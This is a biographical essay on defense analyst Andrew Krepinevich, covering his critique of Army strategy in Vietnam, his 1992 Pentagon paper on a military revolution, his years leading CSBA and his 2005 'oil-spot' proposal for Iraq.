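# Andrew F. Krepinevich Jr.: His Career from the Army to CSBA and the Hudson Institute

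## West Point, Harvard and The Army and Vietnam, 1972 to 1986

Andrew F. Krepinevich Jr. (born 1950) is an American defense analyst who writes about how well armed forces prepare for their next war. He was an Army officer from 1972 to 1993, and during that time he taught at the US Military Academy at West Point, worked on the staffs of three secretaries of defense, and joined the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that makes long-term comparisons of military powers. He then led the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defense research institute in Washington, until 2016. He is now a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a policy institute also in Washington. His main works are *The Army and Vietnam* (1986), a 1992 Pentagon paper on a coming military revolution, and *The Origins of Victory* (2023).

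In conventional war, regular armies fight in the open with tanks, artillery and aircraft to destroy each other's forces or take ground. Insurgents are usually too weak to fight this way, so they live among the population, draw recruits, food and information from it, and wear the government down over years. Counterinsurgency means fighting such a movement by protecting and winning over the people it depends on. In Vietnam, the Americans mostly called this pacification. Net assessment, the specialty of Krepinevich's later Pentagon years, compares rival military powers by their trends, strategies and weaknesses as well as the size of their forces.

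He graduated from West Point in 1972, the year the last American ground combat battalion left Vietnam, and served first in air defense artillery, according to the West Point Association of Graduates. He earned a master's degree in public administration from Harvard in 1980 and later a doctorate there. Sources date the doctorate to 1983 or 1984, most likely because the dissertation is dated 1983 and the degree 1984. The dissertation, *The Army Concept and Vietnam: A Case Study in Organizational Failure*, became a book with a less blunt title, *The Army and Vietnam*.

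He finished the degree during his four years teaching in West Point's Department of Social Sciences, which officers call "Sosh". In *The Insurgents* (2013), the journalist Fred Kaplan followed a loose group of officers, including David Petraeus and Krepinevich, who tried to bring counterinsurgency back into the Army. The Daily Beast, in its review of the book, put the department at the center of their network.

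### The Army Concept

In *The Army and Vietnam*, Krepinevich asked why an army with more firepower, more mobility and complete command of the air could not beat a smaller and poorer one. He argued that the Army had a fixed idea of war well before the first American battalion landed, which he called the Army Concept. In his review of the book, William Colby described the concept's two parts as a focus on conventional war and a reliance on heavy firepower to keep American casualties low. Colby, who had run the pacification effort in Vietnam, thought Krepinevich was largely right.

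The Concept had worked in Europe in the Second World War, and it suited a possible war there against the Soviet Union. According to Krepinevich, the trouble began in the early 1960s, when President Kennedy pressed the Army to prepare for guerrilla wars as well. The Army responded with boards, studies and briefings but changed its basic approach very little.

This is the best-documented part of the book. Krepinevich used the Army's official records and oral histories, along with his own interviews. The most detailed summary of his findings is Knowt's *Hist Final outside reading*, an unsigned review essay on a site for students' notes. As late as 1964, the Army had no field manual specifically on counterinsurgency. In 1965, the infantry school at Fort Benning gave a little over half its time to "insurgency related instruction", but only 16 percent of the instruction was mainly about counterinsurgency.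 The Army War College, which prepares senior officers, first gave the subject a three-week block in 1969, four years after combat troops went in. Elsewhere, instructors relabeled old courses or marched trainees through mock Viet Cong villages that were often under snow in winter. Soldiers seldom practiced the core of the job, which was patrolling one small area for months, working at night, and learning who in the village belonged to the insurgents' organization.

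American advisers modeled the South Vietnamese army on their own and trained it in division and corps maneuvers. At the village of Ap Bac in 1963, that army had helicopters and armored carriers but lost to a single Viet Cong battalion. Krepinevich blamed the defeat on eight years of the wrong training. The Knowt reviewer fairly objects that Ap Bac was a conventional fight, and that an army that loses one with those advantages has problems that counterinsurgency training would not have fixed.

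Krepinevich thought General William Westmoreland, the American commander from 1964 to 1968, sent his battalions on search-and-destroy operations more from instinct than choice. The Army of 1965 had trained and equipped itself for one kind of war, and its senior officers had known no other. In Frontline's 2007 interview *Lt. Col. Andrew Krepinevich (Ret.)*, he described Westmoreland's plan as finding the enemy's main forces, leaving the South Vietnamese to protect their own people, and killing enemy soldiers faster than new ones could join. This strategy of attrition had a flaw, because an enemy who decides when to fight and when to slip away also decides, within limits, how many men he loses. The Viet Cong broke off contact when it suited them and went back to the villages, where their recruits came from.

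Krepinevich proposed starting with the villages instead. According to the publisher's description on the bookseller Woodslane's site, he thought this required light infantry, restraint with firepower, and attention to the country's political and social problems. He explained the reasoning to Frontline when speaking of Iraq, and it applies equally to Vietnam. A war against insurgents is an intelligence war, because an army that knows who and where they are can defeat them. Villagers know this, but they will share it only if they feel safe from reprisal and have some stake in the government's success. Heavy shelling gives them neither.

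Krepinevich did not think the Army had learned this by 1986. *Publishers Weekly* (1986) considered his more significant point to be that Vietnam had barely changed the Army's doctrine for small wars. Kirkus Reviews quoted with approval his warning that "America's enemies are not going to play to its military strong suits."

### The Marines' alternative

The book's case for pacification relies on a method that Americans had tried. Nimmo and Beaudin describe it in *The Creation of the Marine Corps' Combined Action Platoons*. The Marines, who held the northern provinces, planned to clear an area, hold it, and let the held ground spread like an inkblot. Holding it was the hard part. In theory, a platoon of Popular Forces, the local militia, guarded each village. The Marines added a squad of their own to the militia platoon and called the joint unit a Combined Action Platoon.

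A squad had about a dozen men under a sergeant. They lived in the village, trained the militia, and went out every night in mixed patrols of perhaps five Marines and five farmers. The Marine Corps Association's *The Combined Action Platoon* reports that none of the 209 villages protected this way returned to enemy control. That figure probably overstates the method's success, because it comes from the Marines' own side and troops had usually driven the Viet Cong out of the villages first. But *Reconsidering American Strategy in Vietnam*, a historian's chapter that is otherwise wary of such claims, cites a favorable view from outside the Marines. Douglas Blaufarb, an analyst at the RAND research institute, thought wider use of these tactics could have made a real difference.

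The program stayed small, with 57 platoons in January 1967 and 114 at its peak in 1970, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The Marine commander, General Lewis Walt, had to take men from his two infantry divisions to fill the platoons because Washington had capped troop numbers. Krepinevich complained that the Army, which could have copied the idea on a large scale, "left counterinsurgency to the RVNAF", the South Vietnamese armed forces, and sought big battles.

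Westmoreland replied in his memoirs that he lacked the men to put a squad in every village, and that the enemy could destroy scattered squads one at a time. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because the 114 platoons used about 2,000 Americans, or some 18 each. At that rate, a thousand platoons would have needed around 18,000 men from a force that reached 536,000. The second objection is much stronger. Twelve men and some farmers could handle a guerrilla cell, but a North Vietnamese regiment would overrun them, so other troops had to keep it away. Most of the later argument about the book is over this second objection.

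### Palmer and the historians

General Bruce Palmer Jr., a retired vice chief of staff of the Army, was the first to press this criticism. He had held senior command in Vietnam and so belonged to the "Army brass" whom Krepinevich blamed. His review of *The Army and Vietnam* in the US Army War College's *Parameters* (1986) called the book "a long, rambling, one-sided discourse" and found "a crippling naivete" in it. Palmer thought Krepinevich blamed the Army for the failings of the whole government. For example, national intelligence estimates had expressed fear of a Chinese invasion for years, so the fear was not confined to the generals. Palmer also complained that the story stops soon after the Tet offensive of early 1968, more than six years before the war ended.

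His central objection was that the village war and the big war were parts of the same war. Hanoi could always escalate, as it did in 1964 when it sent its first large regular units south, before American combat troops had arrived. Even if pacification had crushed the Viet Cong, the South would still have faced the North Vietnamese Army, which eventually overran it.

Krepinevich answered this in the book, though critics often overlook his answer. He argued that pacification might have dealt the insurgents "a crippling blow at a low enough cost" for American troops to stay and meet an invasion, though he did not claim that pacification alone would stop one. On this view, the high cost of attrition exhausted public patience, and the troops had gone home by the time the invasion came. The argument is coherent, but it relies heavily on the assumption that Americans would have supported a less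 costly war for long enough.

Palmer's review was less harsh than its reputation suggests. He praised the chapters on advisers and Special Forces, called the critique of attrition "devastating", and agreed that the United States had missed the insurgency in the 1950s, when it might still have been stopped. He also agreed that the Army of 1986 lacked an adequate counterinsurgency doctrine, and wrote that this was Krepinevich's message "and it should be heeded."

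Colonel Harry Summers had already argued nearly the reverse of Krepinevich's thesis. In *On Strategy* (1981), a book that war colleges used widely, Summers held that by 1965 the real war was an offensive by North Vietnam's regulars, and that the Army had missed this because it was preoccupied with counterinsurgency. He thought the Army should have cut the South off from the North by holding a line from the Demilitarized Zone across Laos to the Thai border. Krepinevich's records are good evidence against the claim that the Army was preoccupied with counterinsurgency, which made up only 16 percent of its infantry instruction. But course schedules can't establish whether the line across Laos would have worked.

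Dale Andrade, a historian at the US Army Center of Military History, thinks both men were wrong to suppose that there was a simple choice. Writing for HistoryNet, he stressed that the Communists fielded guerrillas and large regular formations together, so a strategy against only one of them would fail. Westmoreland knew this. He compared the guerrillas to termites in a house and the main forces to "bully boys with crowbars", and he attacked the main forces first because they were the more immediate threat. In 1967, also under Westmoreland, the Americans put their scattered pacification programs under one organization. His troops patrolled in small groups too. In the last quarter of 1965, the 1st Infantry Division ran 2,919 operations with units smaller than a battalion and 59 with larger ones.

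The patrol numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because a company that sweeps the jungle for a regiment and moves on is doing a different job from a squad that sleeps in the village. Andrade himself cites a wartime study that found the enemy chose the time, place and duration of three-quarters of the battles, which is very nearly Krepinevich's case against attrition. Army generals who had served in Vietnam were also divided over search-and-destroy. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, surveyed them, 38 percent called it sound, 26 percent sound at first but not later, and 32 percent not sound, according to another HistoryNet article. Andrade's point about sequence is harder to rebut, because South Vietnam was close to collapse under attack from large units in 1965, and village squads would not have saved it that year.

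Krepinevich and others treated PROVN, a 1966 Army staff study of the pacification effort commissioned by the chief of staff, as the winning strategy that Westmoreland turned down. Andrew Birtle, who has written two books on the Army's counterinsurgency doctrine, reread the study and found that it accepted the need for large operations against main forces and agreed with most of what Westmoreland was doing. Gentile (2008), in *Birtle ON PROVN*, declared the earlier interpretation demolished.

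Birtle seems to be right about PROVN, and Krepinevich's reading of it needs correcting. But PROVN also stated that the critical actions were those in the villages, districts and provinces: "This is where the war must be fought". Steve Blair replied under Gentile's article that Westmoreland may have agreed with parts of the study, but there is little evidence that he acted on them. Krepinevich's stronger evidence, about what the Army taught and how it built its units, does not depend on PROVN.

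The most sympathetic portrait of Westmoreland is by Gregory Daddis, an Army colonel who taught history at West Point. Daddis (2014), introducing his book *Westmoreland's War*, asked whether American strategy was ever just attrition. He pointed to the 1st Infantry Division, which tried to include South Vietnamese units in its pacification work and found that success depended on the quality of those units, which was uneven. The National's *Slayer or strategist* quotes his suggestion that Westmoreland was "a good general fighting a bad war". Murry (2016), in *The On-Going Battle for the Soul of the Army*, objected that Daddis relied on official reports, even though a 1970 War College study had described commanders "determined to submit acceptably optimistic reports". Murry's essay is a polemic that mostly defends a different author, but his concern about the reports is valid.

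It applies to Krepinevich as well, since he too worked from Army files, but it weakens his argument less. Schools under presidential pressure had good reason to overstate how much counterinsurgency they taught, so if his numbers are wrong, the true ones were probably lower.

Krepinevich could not show from the files that his alternative would have succeeded, and the most damaging evidence against it comes from studies of single provinces. *Learning to Forget*, a history of the Army's counterinsurgency doctrine from Vietnam to Iraq, draws on several. Eric Bergerud found that the 25th Infantry Division followed many of the classic principles of counterinsurgency in Hau Nghia province but could not loosen the insurgents' hold, because they had far deeper roots in rural society than the Saigon government did. Defenders of pacification can point to the campaign of late 1968 and after, when the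 share of hamlets rated secure rose from 70 to 86 percent in about seven months. But the officials who produced those ratings were also judged by them, and the gains came after the Tet offensive had cost the Communists tens of thousands of men. This timing fits Andrade's order of events, main forces first and villages second, at least as well as Krepinevich's.

### The cost to his career

Kaplan presents the aftermath as punishment. He writes that officers correctly saw Palmer's review as a death sentence for Krepinevich's career. Krepinevich went to staff jobs in the Pentagon, another combat command was "out of the question", and West Point would not have him back to speak.

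The record partly supports this account. The West Point Association of Graduates lists no command after the book. But it also reports that General Carl Vuono, who became Army chief of staff in 1987, recommended Krepinevich to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger as his assistant for special projects. Although the association gives no date, Weinberger left office in November 1987, some sixteen months after the book came out, so the recommendation cannot have come long after the review and may have come before it. Krepinevich was a major in 1986 and retired as a lieutenant colonel, so the Army promoted him after the book. "Death sentence" is therefore too strong a term for what happened to his career. It is plausible that his hopes of command ended, though Kaplan's evidence is interviews given long afterward, and an officer who had already spent years at Harvard and in a classroom was not an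 obvious candidate for command anyway.

Any ban West Point imposed on Krepinevich did not last. Its graduates' association gave him its Distinguished Graduate Award for 2020. In a tribute for the award, General Peter Chiarelli, a former vice chief of staff, said he knew of no officer of any rank who had "left a larger legacy on our Army". Such tributes are usually generous, and Krepinevich had told Frontline in 2007 that Chiarelli was one of the few generals who understood counterinsurgency. The pandemic delayed the ceremony, and Krepinevich received the medal on the parade ground at West Point on September 11, 2021, as Pryor (2021) reported in *Distinguished graduates have their day in the sun at alumni ceremony*.

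## The Pentagon and the 1992 assessment of a military revolution

Krepinevich went to the Pentagon in the late 1980s to work for Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, and he stayed on under Weinberger's successors, Frank Carlucci and Dick Cheney. Around 1990 he moved to the Office of Net Assessment (ONA) as a military assistant to its director, Andrew Marshall. There he wrote the paper that started the American debate about a coming revolution in warfare.

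### Marshall's office

Marshall ran ONA from its founding in 1973 until January 2015. For most of the Cold War, the office compared American and Soviet forces and asked which way the balance was moving. In *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), Krepinevich put its staff at about a dozen and its research budget at roughly $20 million, and praised its "often contrarian" analysis. One author or a small group typically wrote each assessment, using secret information. Marshall usually aimed to show senior officials which decisions they would face, and he left the answers to them.

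Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment on March 13, 2025, in a memo obtained by Breaking Defense (*Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). According to an online encyclopedia entry, *Office of Net Assessment*, the Washington Post reported that October that he had restored it at a lower level. But in June 2026, the Department of Defense's *Key Officials* (2026) still listed Net Assessment among former and disestablished positions.

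### From Soviet theory to an American paper

The idea of a new revolution in warfare came from Soviet officers who were watching American weapons programs. One such program was Assault Breaker, which began in 1978. An airborne radar would find columns of tanks far behind the front, and within minutes missiles would scatter guided bomblets over them. The Soviets had spent a decade building up their tank forces and could see the threat to them. They called such a system a reconnaissance-strike complex, meaning wide-area sensors, accurate weapons, and automated command, linked closely enough to hit a target almost as soon as the sensors find it.

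Watts (2013), in *The Evolution of Precision Strike*, cites Soviet estimates that such systems would reach ten times deeper than Second World War weapons and destroy their targets with a single shot 60 to 90 percent of the time. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, predicted that conventional weapons would become more destructive by "at least an order of magnitude", or tenfold, and so come closer to nuclear ones. CSBA's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* quotes him as a source of the hypothesis that Krepinevich set out to test.

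Marshall's office had noticed these writings in the 1970s. In his foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), the published edition of the paper, Marshall recalled that the Americans were building the new weapons while the Soviets did the thinking about them. ONA first tried to worry the Soviets more by recommending further investment in the systems they feared. In the mid-1980s, well before the Gulf War, Marshall and Charles Wolf led a working group for a government commission on long-term strategy and told the commission to expect major change in warfare over the next twenty years.

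According to Krepinevich's introduction, Marshall told a meeting on December 19, 1990, that he wanted to move beyond Cold War comparisons, even though the Soviet Union still existed. American forces were then gathering in the Persian Gulf. Two days later he asked Krepinevich to think about how military competition might change. They met again on January 24, 1991, early in the air campaign against Iraq, and discussed how they would recognize a new form of blitzkrieg. Marshall remarked that such changes had usually taken armed forces by surprise.

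The project formally began on August 1, 1991, when Marshall proposed it to a small group of advisers. He doubted that anyone could do such an assessment, but the group thought the subject too important to ignore, and Krepinevich got the job. He chaired panels of experts from inside and outside the Defense Department, and hardly any of the work was secret. Marshall hoped the panels would give people a common vocabulary for the subject. The panels largely agreed that the Soviets had been right.

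The Office of Net Assessment's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992) emphasizes this "strong consensus", but it is fairly weak evidence because ONA had convened the experts and they met soon after a very one-sided victory. Marshall conceded in his cover memo, included in the declassified copy, that Desert Storm had "a major role in creating this consensus". He sent the paper to the defense secretary and his deputy in July 1992, described its conclusions as somewhat tentative, and urged them to read at least the final section. The reviews were mostly favorable, which surprised Krepinevich and Marshall because the paper implied that the services would have to make fundamental reforms.

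### The four elements

Krepinevich defined a military revolution as having four elements: new technology, military systems that use it, new operational concepts, and organizations adapted to carry them out. An operational concept describes how forces would fight to solve a particular military problem. Together the four elements change the character of war, and the size of the change matters more than its speed. Mechanized warfare, for example, took a generation to develop. Krepinevich thought the new revolution might raise military capabilities by "as much as an order of magnitude or more" over those of the previous ten to twenty years, and that the transition could take another decade or two, perhaps longer.

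His main example was the fall of France in 1940. Both France and Germany had tanks, aircraft and radios. The French planned to use theirs to fight more effectively in the style of the First World War, while the Germans combined them in panzer divisions that broke through the front and opened the way for ordinary infantry. Krepinevich traced the difference partly to Germany's defeat in 1918. The Treaty of Versailles had cut the German army to 100,000 men and taken away its tanks and planes, so its officers had no old equipment to protect and good reason to look for a quick way to win. British strategists had described mobile armored warfare first, but the British army never reorganized itself to fight that way.

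From this he concluded that organization is the hardest element to change. *The Army and Vietnam* had similarly criticized the Army for acquiring helicopters but keeping its old idea of war. He also pointed out that a revolution gives one side a lasting advantage only if its rivals fail to adopt the same changes. The United States and Japan both developed carrier aviation between the wars, so neither dominated the sea as Germany dominated the land from 1939 to 1942.

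The political scientist Stephen Biddle rejects the whole pattern. He argues that none of the proposed definitions identifies any revolutionary period in conventional warfare since 1918, according to CSBA's *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010). If he is right, even the blitzkrieg doesn't qualify. Biddle's standard may be too strict, but the paper relies heavily on the 1940 campaign, which France lost not only because of its organization.

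### The war Krepinevich expected

The paper named three technologies behind the new revolution: faster collection and sharing of information, accurate long-range weapons, and computer simulation. The decisive step would be to connect the networks that find targets to the weapons that hit them, forming an American reconnaissance-strike complex. A country with one could attack an enemy's leadership, communications and power supply all at once on the first day of a war, without defeating its army first.

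War would then become a contest between "hiders" and "finders", because each side could probably destroy anything it could see. Krepinevich thought this would be dangerous if two such powers faced each other. The side that lost its sensors first would lose most of its ability to fight, so each would be tempted to shoot first, and their forces might end up permanently on hair-trigger alert.

Krepinevich compared the Gulf War to the 1917 battle of Cambrai, which had given an early indication of what tanks could do, and judged that the United States in 1992 was at a stage equivalent to the early 1920s. American forces had needed nearly six months to link their systems. Even then, commanders had more information than they could use, and some worked from rough grids sketched on paper because the maps had not reached them.

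Krepinevich also listed "sunset systems" that would slowly become less central: tanks, piloted aircraft, large warships such as carriers, and large satellites. Smaller, stealthier and often unmanned systems would take over much of their work. He didn't want to scrap the sunset systems yet, since no other country could match them and a small spearhead of new forces could open the way for traditional ones. He thought Germany and Japan had the resources to compete immediately if they chose to, and put China in the second rank of rivals, with India, Israel and perhaps Brazil.

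### The streetfighter state

However, Krepinevich thought the most formidable threat over the next ten to twenty years would arguably be a poorer country that refused to compete on these terms. It would have Cold War weapons, including nuclear arms and cruise missiles, and a strategy learned from North Vietnam and Iran. He called it a "streetfighter state" because it would accept far more punishment than its opponents.

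Such a state would try to avoid fighting the United States at all. It would use terrorism, subversion and insurgency against its neighbors, keep each act too small or ambiguous to justify an American response, and call for negotiations while it held on to its gains. If it was in a hurry, it might seize territory quickly, as Iraq had done in Kuwait.

If American forces came anyway, the streetfighter would try to blind both sides, for example by setting off a nuclear weapon in space, because it depended less on satellites than the Americans did. It would surround important targets with hostages and place troops next to reactors and chemical plants, where even an accurate strike could cause a disaster. It might blow up some of the plants itself and blame the Americans. An occupying army would then face guerrillas, burning oil wells and ruined water supplies.

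The reasoning comes directly from the Vietnam War, in which the enemy avoided the kind of fighting the Army had prepared for. Krepinevich said the scenario was probably a worst case, and no state has carried out all of it. The last stage was the most accurate. The United States defeated Iraq's regular army within weeks in 2003 and then fought insurgents there for years, although Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

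### Four issues for the Pentagon

The paper ended with four issues for the Pentagon's leaders. The first was how to identify the right innovations, perhaps through war games and experimental units. The second was how to get the services to adopt them. Krepinevich had found that peacetime innovation depended on senior officers who protected and promoted talented juniors, since few would otherwise risk their careers for a new idea. He had probably lost his own chance of command because of a critical book he wrote.

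The third issue was how to buy weapons. The Pentagon bought equipment to meet detailed requirements, but nobody could write sensible requirements for a kind of war that did not exist yet. Krepinevich suggested buying moderate numbers of new systems for experiments. The last issue was whether to share the new capabilities with allies, lend them, or keep a lead over everyone. He proposed no major policy change in the near term and wrote that the first priority should be to shrink the forces without demoralizing them.

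### A new name and a second assessment

Krepinevich soon found that the phrase "military-technical revolution" in the paper's title encouraged readers to think mainly of technology, the mistake he had warned against, so "revolution in military affairs" replaced it. Both terms came from Soviet writing. He came to prefer "military revolution", which historians already used and which had no Soviet associations. In *Cavalry to Computer*, his 1994 article in The National Interest, he counted as many as ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century, beginning with two in the Hundred Years' War.

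ONA completed a second, more comprehensive assessment in July 1993. In a memo the following month, Marshall wrote that the most important task was "a more active search for insights" into changes of doctrine and organization. Lawrence (2025), a military historian who prefers to speak of an evolution in military affairs, posted the memo as *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions*. Marshall also encouraged wider discussion, and in a *Joint Force Quarterly* article, two officers on his staff, FitzSimonds and van Tol, urged junior officers to write about the subject.

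Marshall was less certain than many of his followers. In a May 1994 memo, published in 2011 as *Marshall at the Revolution*, he wrote that the revolution "remains a hypothesis or conjecture" and might come over the next 20 to 30 years. He was willing to cut the forces further to pay for work on it. In Senate testimony quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he gave a range of 20 to 50 years. Such a long range acknowledged the uncertainty but also made the forecast hard to disprove.

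### How the forecast held up

The paper was right about guided weapons, which did bring a tenfold gain in the narrow sense of effectiveness per target destroyed. In the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, 92 percent of the more than 230,000 munitions used were unguided. In 2003 the Americans used fewer than 28,000, and about 65 percent were guided, as CSBA reported in 2010. A Pentagon advisory panel estimated after the first war that a guided weapon was 12 to 20 times as effective per target destroyed as an unguided one.

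According to the same CSBA report, the revolution had not arrived. American forces had mostly used guided weapons to do familiar jobs more efficiently, and against weak opponents. CSBA compared this to Germany's 1939 campaign in Poland, which did not test German forces against a major power. Measured against Krepinevich's definition, the United States had the new technology and systems but had changed its operations and organization much less. This verdict carries some weight because Krepinevich was running CSBA at the time.

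Competition from other countries came late. Barry Watts, a former ONA officer and later Krepinevich's co-author on a biography of Marshall, found in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (2011) that only the United States could yet carry out precision strikes worldwide. Many people in the 1990s had expected rival reconnaissance-strike complexes to fight long-distance duels. CSBA's *Precision Strike*, a short version of Watts's 2013 study, concluded, "This is not what has happened."

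The criticism fits the debate of the 1990s better than the 1992 paper, in which Krepinevich saw no immediate challenger and expected Russia to lack the money for at least a decade. He made a worse error of timing about regional powers, writing that in ten years the equivalent of Iraq would "almost certainly" be more formidable than Iraq in 1990, but the Iraqi army of 2003 was much weaker.

China became the main competitor, and by 2010 it was developing a ballistic missile to hit aircraft carriers. Krepinevich has since credited ONA with anticipating China's challenge decades in advance. The 1992 paper gives little support to this claim, because it mentions China only in lists of possible competitors. Watts expected that by 2040 to 2050 carriers might be too vulnerable to operate near missiles like China's, and that massed ground forces and large bases would be highly vulnerable. Much of this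 forecast repeats Krepinevich's list of sunset systems but gives a later date.

New systems have not yet replaced the sunset systems. In 2010 the Pentagon still planned to buy 2,443 piloted F-35 fighters. The Air Force had developed a small robotic weapon that could search an area and choose its own targets, but dropped it because senior officers were uneasy about the idea. In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled a family of lighter combat vehicles, partly because fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan had made him doubt that better information could replace armor. The "information dominance" central to the 1992 paper proved much harder to achieve than accurate strikes.

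The strategist Colin Gray had raised some of these doubts in 1996. He predicted that opponents would adapt, that commercial technology would spread quickly, and that dependence on information would create new weaknesses. He also thought precision strike would play only a supporting role in small, deeply political wars. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, finds that Gray was right in many ways. The Americans built a reconnaissance-strike complex, but in Wirtz's view it lost "some of its luster" as a way to win wars by itself. Krepinevich had anticipated part of this objection with his streetfighter state, though many later enthusiasts paid it less attention.

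Drones have reopened the debate about a military revolution. In October 2026, Horowitz, Pettyjohn and colleagues discussed on the War on the Rocks podcast *What's a Revolution in Military Affairs Good For?* whether one is happening now and whether it involves more than drones and AI. Wirtz regards the drones over Ukraine as the next phase of the revolution that Soviet theorists described in the 1970s, though he thinks it is too early to judge how well drones would do against a stronger combined force. The 1992 paper predicted small, unmanned systems and a battlefield where being seen is dangerous. But Krepinevich expected the cost of sensors, satellites and networks to keep most countries out of the competition, whereas Wirtz cites an estimate that ten $500 drones can disable a $10 million tank.

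## Leading the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, 1993 to 2016

Krepinevich left the Army in 1993 and took over the Defense Budget Project, a small research group in Washington. He renamed it the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) and ran it until 2016.

### Who founded CSBA

Sources differ on who founded CSBA and when because they describe different events. Gordon Adams, a political scientist who had written a study of the arms industry's ties to government, set up the Defense Budget Project in 1983. He directed it until 1993, according to the Wilson Center's *Gordon Adams*, then oversaw national security budgets at the White House. Krepinevich succeeded him. According to CSBA's own history, he "reconstituted" the project under its present name in 1995.

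CSBA has itself been inconsistent about when it began. In December 2015, a CSBA press release called Krepinevich its "founder and president since its inception 22 years ago" (CSBA, 2015), which puts the founding in 1993, two years before CSBA had that name. Less than four months later, Esterrich (2016), in *CSBA 2015 Progress Report*, dated CSBA's work from 1983. Adams founded the organization, and Krepinevich renamed it and broadened its purpose.

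### Budgets, war games and net assessment

The Defense Budget Project had studied what President Reagan's military buildup cost and, after the Cold War, whether smaller budgets could still pay for the country's commitments. Krepinevich continued this work and, as he had at ONA, also studied what kind of war the military should spend its money preparing for.

CSBA used three methods to answer it. Net assessment showed where an American advantage was shrinking. Officers and analysts then played out a particular future conflict in seminar war games, which showed where existing plans would fail. Budget analysis showed what the remedy would cost and what the Pentagon would have to give up to pay for it.

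After Congress capped defense spending in 2011, CSBA also turned the budget step into an exercise. Its web-based Strategic Choices Tool lets users add or cut forces and see how the cost changes. CSBA considers the participants' discussion more valuable than the totals they reach.

### The National Defense Panel and transformation

By the late 1990s the Pentagon had accepted the idea of a military revolution, and its program to rebuild the armed forces for that revolution became known as transformation. Krepinevich helped shape the program from outside. In 1996 Congress required the Pentagon to review its strategy and forces, and created an independent National Defense Panel to conduct a separate review. Krepinevich was one of the panel's nine members, along with four retired generals and admirals.

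The National Defense Panel's *Transforming Defense* (1997) looked ahead to 2020 and placed the United States "on the cusp of a military revolution". The panel expected future enemies to have studied the Gulf War and to attack information systems, the overseas bases that American forces relied on, and the United States itself. It also criticized the Pentagon's requirement that its forces be able to fight two major wars at almost the same time. The panel thought two such wars unlikely and worried that the requirement had become, for some, "a means of justifying current forces". It wanted more experiments with new equipment and units, and it questioned the services' plans for buying Army equipment, ships and tactical aircraft.

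In the National Defense Panel's *Briefing on Report, Transforming Defense* (1997), chairman Philip Odeen told reporters that the services had creative ideas about future war but were investing too little in them. James McCarthy, a retired Air Force general on the panel, said more bluntly that "they haven't started the transition." Much of this was already familiar. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Call It Transformation* (1998) listed four other official studies of future forces from the previous two years.

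The Pentagon's next Quadrennial Defense Review, published in September 2001, set six operational goals for transformation. Four of them closely match challenges that the panel had listed:

| Panel's challenge, 1997 | Pentagon's goal, 2001 |
|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction and threats to the homeland | Protect the homeland and overseas bases, and defeat such weapons |
| Information operations | Protect information systems and conduct information operations |
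| Projecting power without secure bases | Project forces against enemies who try to keep them out |
| Space | Make space systems more capable and harder to disable |

The other two goals were to find and strike enemies wherever they hid and to link the services' information systems. The panel had called for similar capabilities. No goal was devoted to the panel's remaining challenge, fighting in cities, though American troops were fighting in Iraqi cities within two years.

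The match is good evidence that the panel's ideas had reached the Pentagon but weaker evidence of Krepinevich's personal influence. He was one of nine authors, and Andrew Marshall, his former chief at ONA, was leading a separate strategy review for Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld in early 2001. The two men had developed many of these ideas together, so it is hard to tell which of them influenced the Pentagon.

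Krepinevich doubted that the goals would change much. In March 2001 he told Government Executive that American forces were smaller but "very similar to our Cold War force" (*Much is riding on Pentagon's latest 'strategic review'*, 2001). He thought the surest way to protect the status quo was to ask every faction in the Pentagon for its views, as the Quadrennial Defense Review did. That July he saw no widespread support for transformation among the uniformed military, according to Nextgov's *Command, control and change* (2001). He was still complaining that little had changed when Vernon Loeb profiled him in the Washington Post in September 2002. That year Eliot Cohen, a professor of strategic studies, similarly blamed the lack of change on entrenched services, a stubborn bureaucracy and the many interests that profited from traditional weapons, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Transforming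 the Pentagon*.

In the summer of 2003, Krepinevich argued in "The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs," published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that the quick defeat of Iraq's army that spring had not proved the pessimists wrong. He acknowledged that the American military had improved greatly since 1991, when it needed several days to draw up a list of air targets and had to fly the list to the Navy's carriers because the services' communications did not work together. By 2003, it could sometimes hit a target within minutes of finding it.

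But Krepinevich thought these improvements had only made the United States better at the existing way of fighting. In Afghanistan, small teams on the ground had directed air strikes against the Taliban, but American advisers had done much the same in 1972, when they helped stop a far stronger North Vietnamese army. The Iraqi army of 2003 fought with old tanks and no air support, and was in some ways less modern than the German army of 1940.

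Krepinevich was more worried by an American exercise in 2002, in which a minor adversary damaged or destroyed more than a dozen ships of a Navy battle group. He credited the Army with developing lighter forces and the Navy with planning small ships for coastal waters, but he saw "curiously little effort" on long-range strike aircraft, even though missiles increasingly threatened the airfields that short-range planes needed.

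His standard was reasonable, but it also meant that no war the United States was likely to fight soon could prove him wrong.

### "How to Win in Iraq"

By the time the essay on the unfinished revolution appeared, an insurgency was growing in Iraq, which brought Krepinevich back to the subject of his first book, *The Army and Vietnam*. In September 2004 the Army's training command asked him to speak to a conference of generals about the war. He told them he saw no strategy in Iraq, only brigade commanders each trying their own approach. He later told Frontline that none of the generals objected.

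Early in 2005 Krepinevich had dinner with Zalmay Khalilzad, who was about to become ambassador to Iraq and wanted help with a strategy. *Foreign Affairs* heard about their discussions, asked for an article, and published "How to Win in Iraq" in its September/October 2005 issue. According to Outside the Beltway's *How to Win in Iraq*, Krepinevich warned that leaving early could turn the insurgency into a civil war, and he wanted a counterinsurgency strategy instead of a timetable for withdrawal.

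He called his proposal the "oil-spot" strategy. Like the Marines' inkblot in Vietnam, it called for securing one area, staying there and expanding outward, since there were too few troops to secure the whole country at once. Quick reconstruction projects would provide jobs, and local elections could take place without insurgents killing the candidates. The secured area would then supply intelligence and taxes to help the government secure the next one.

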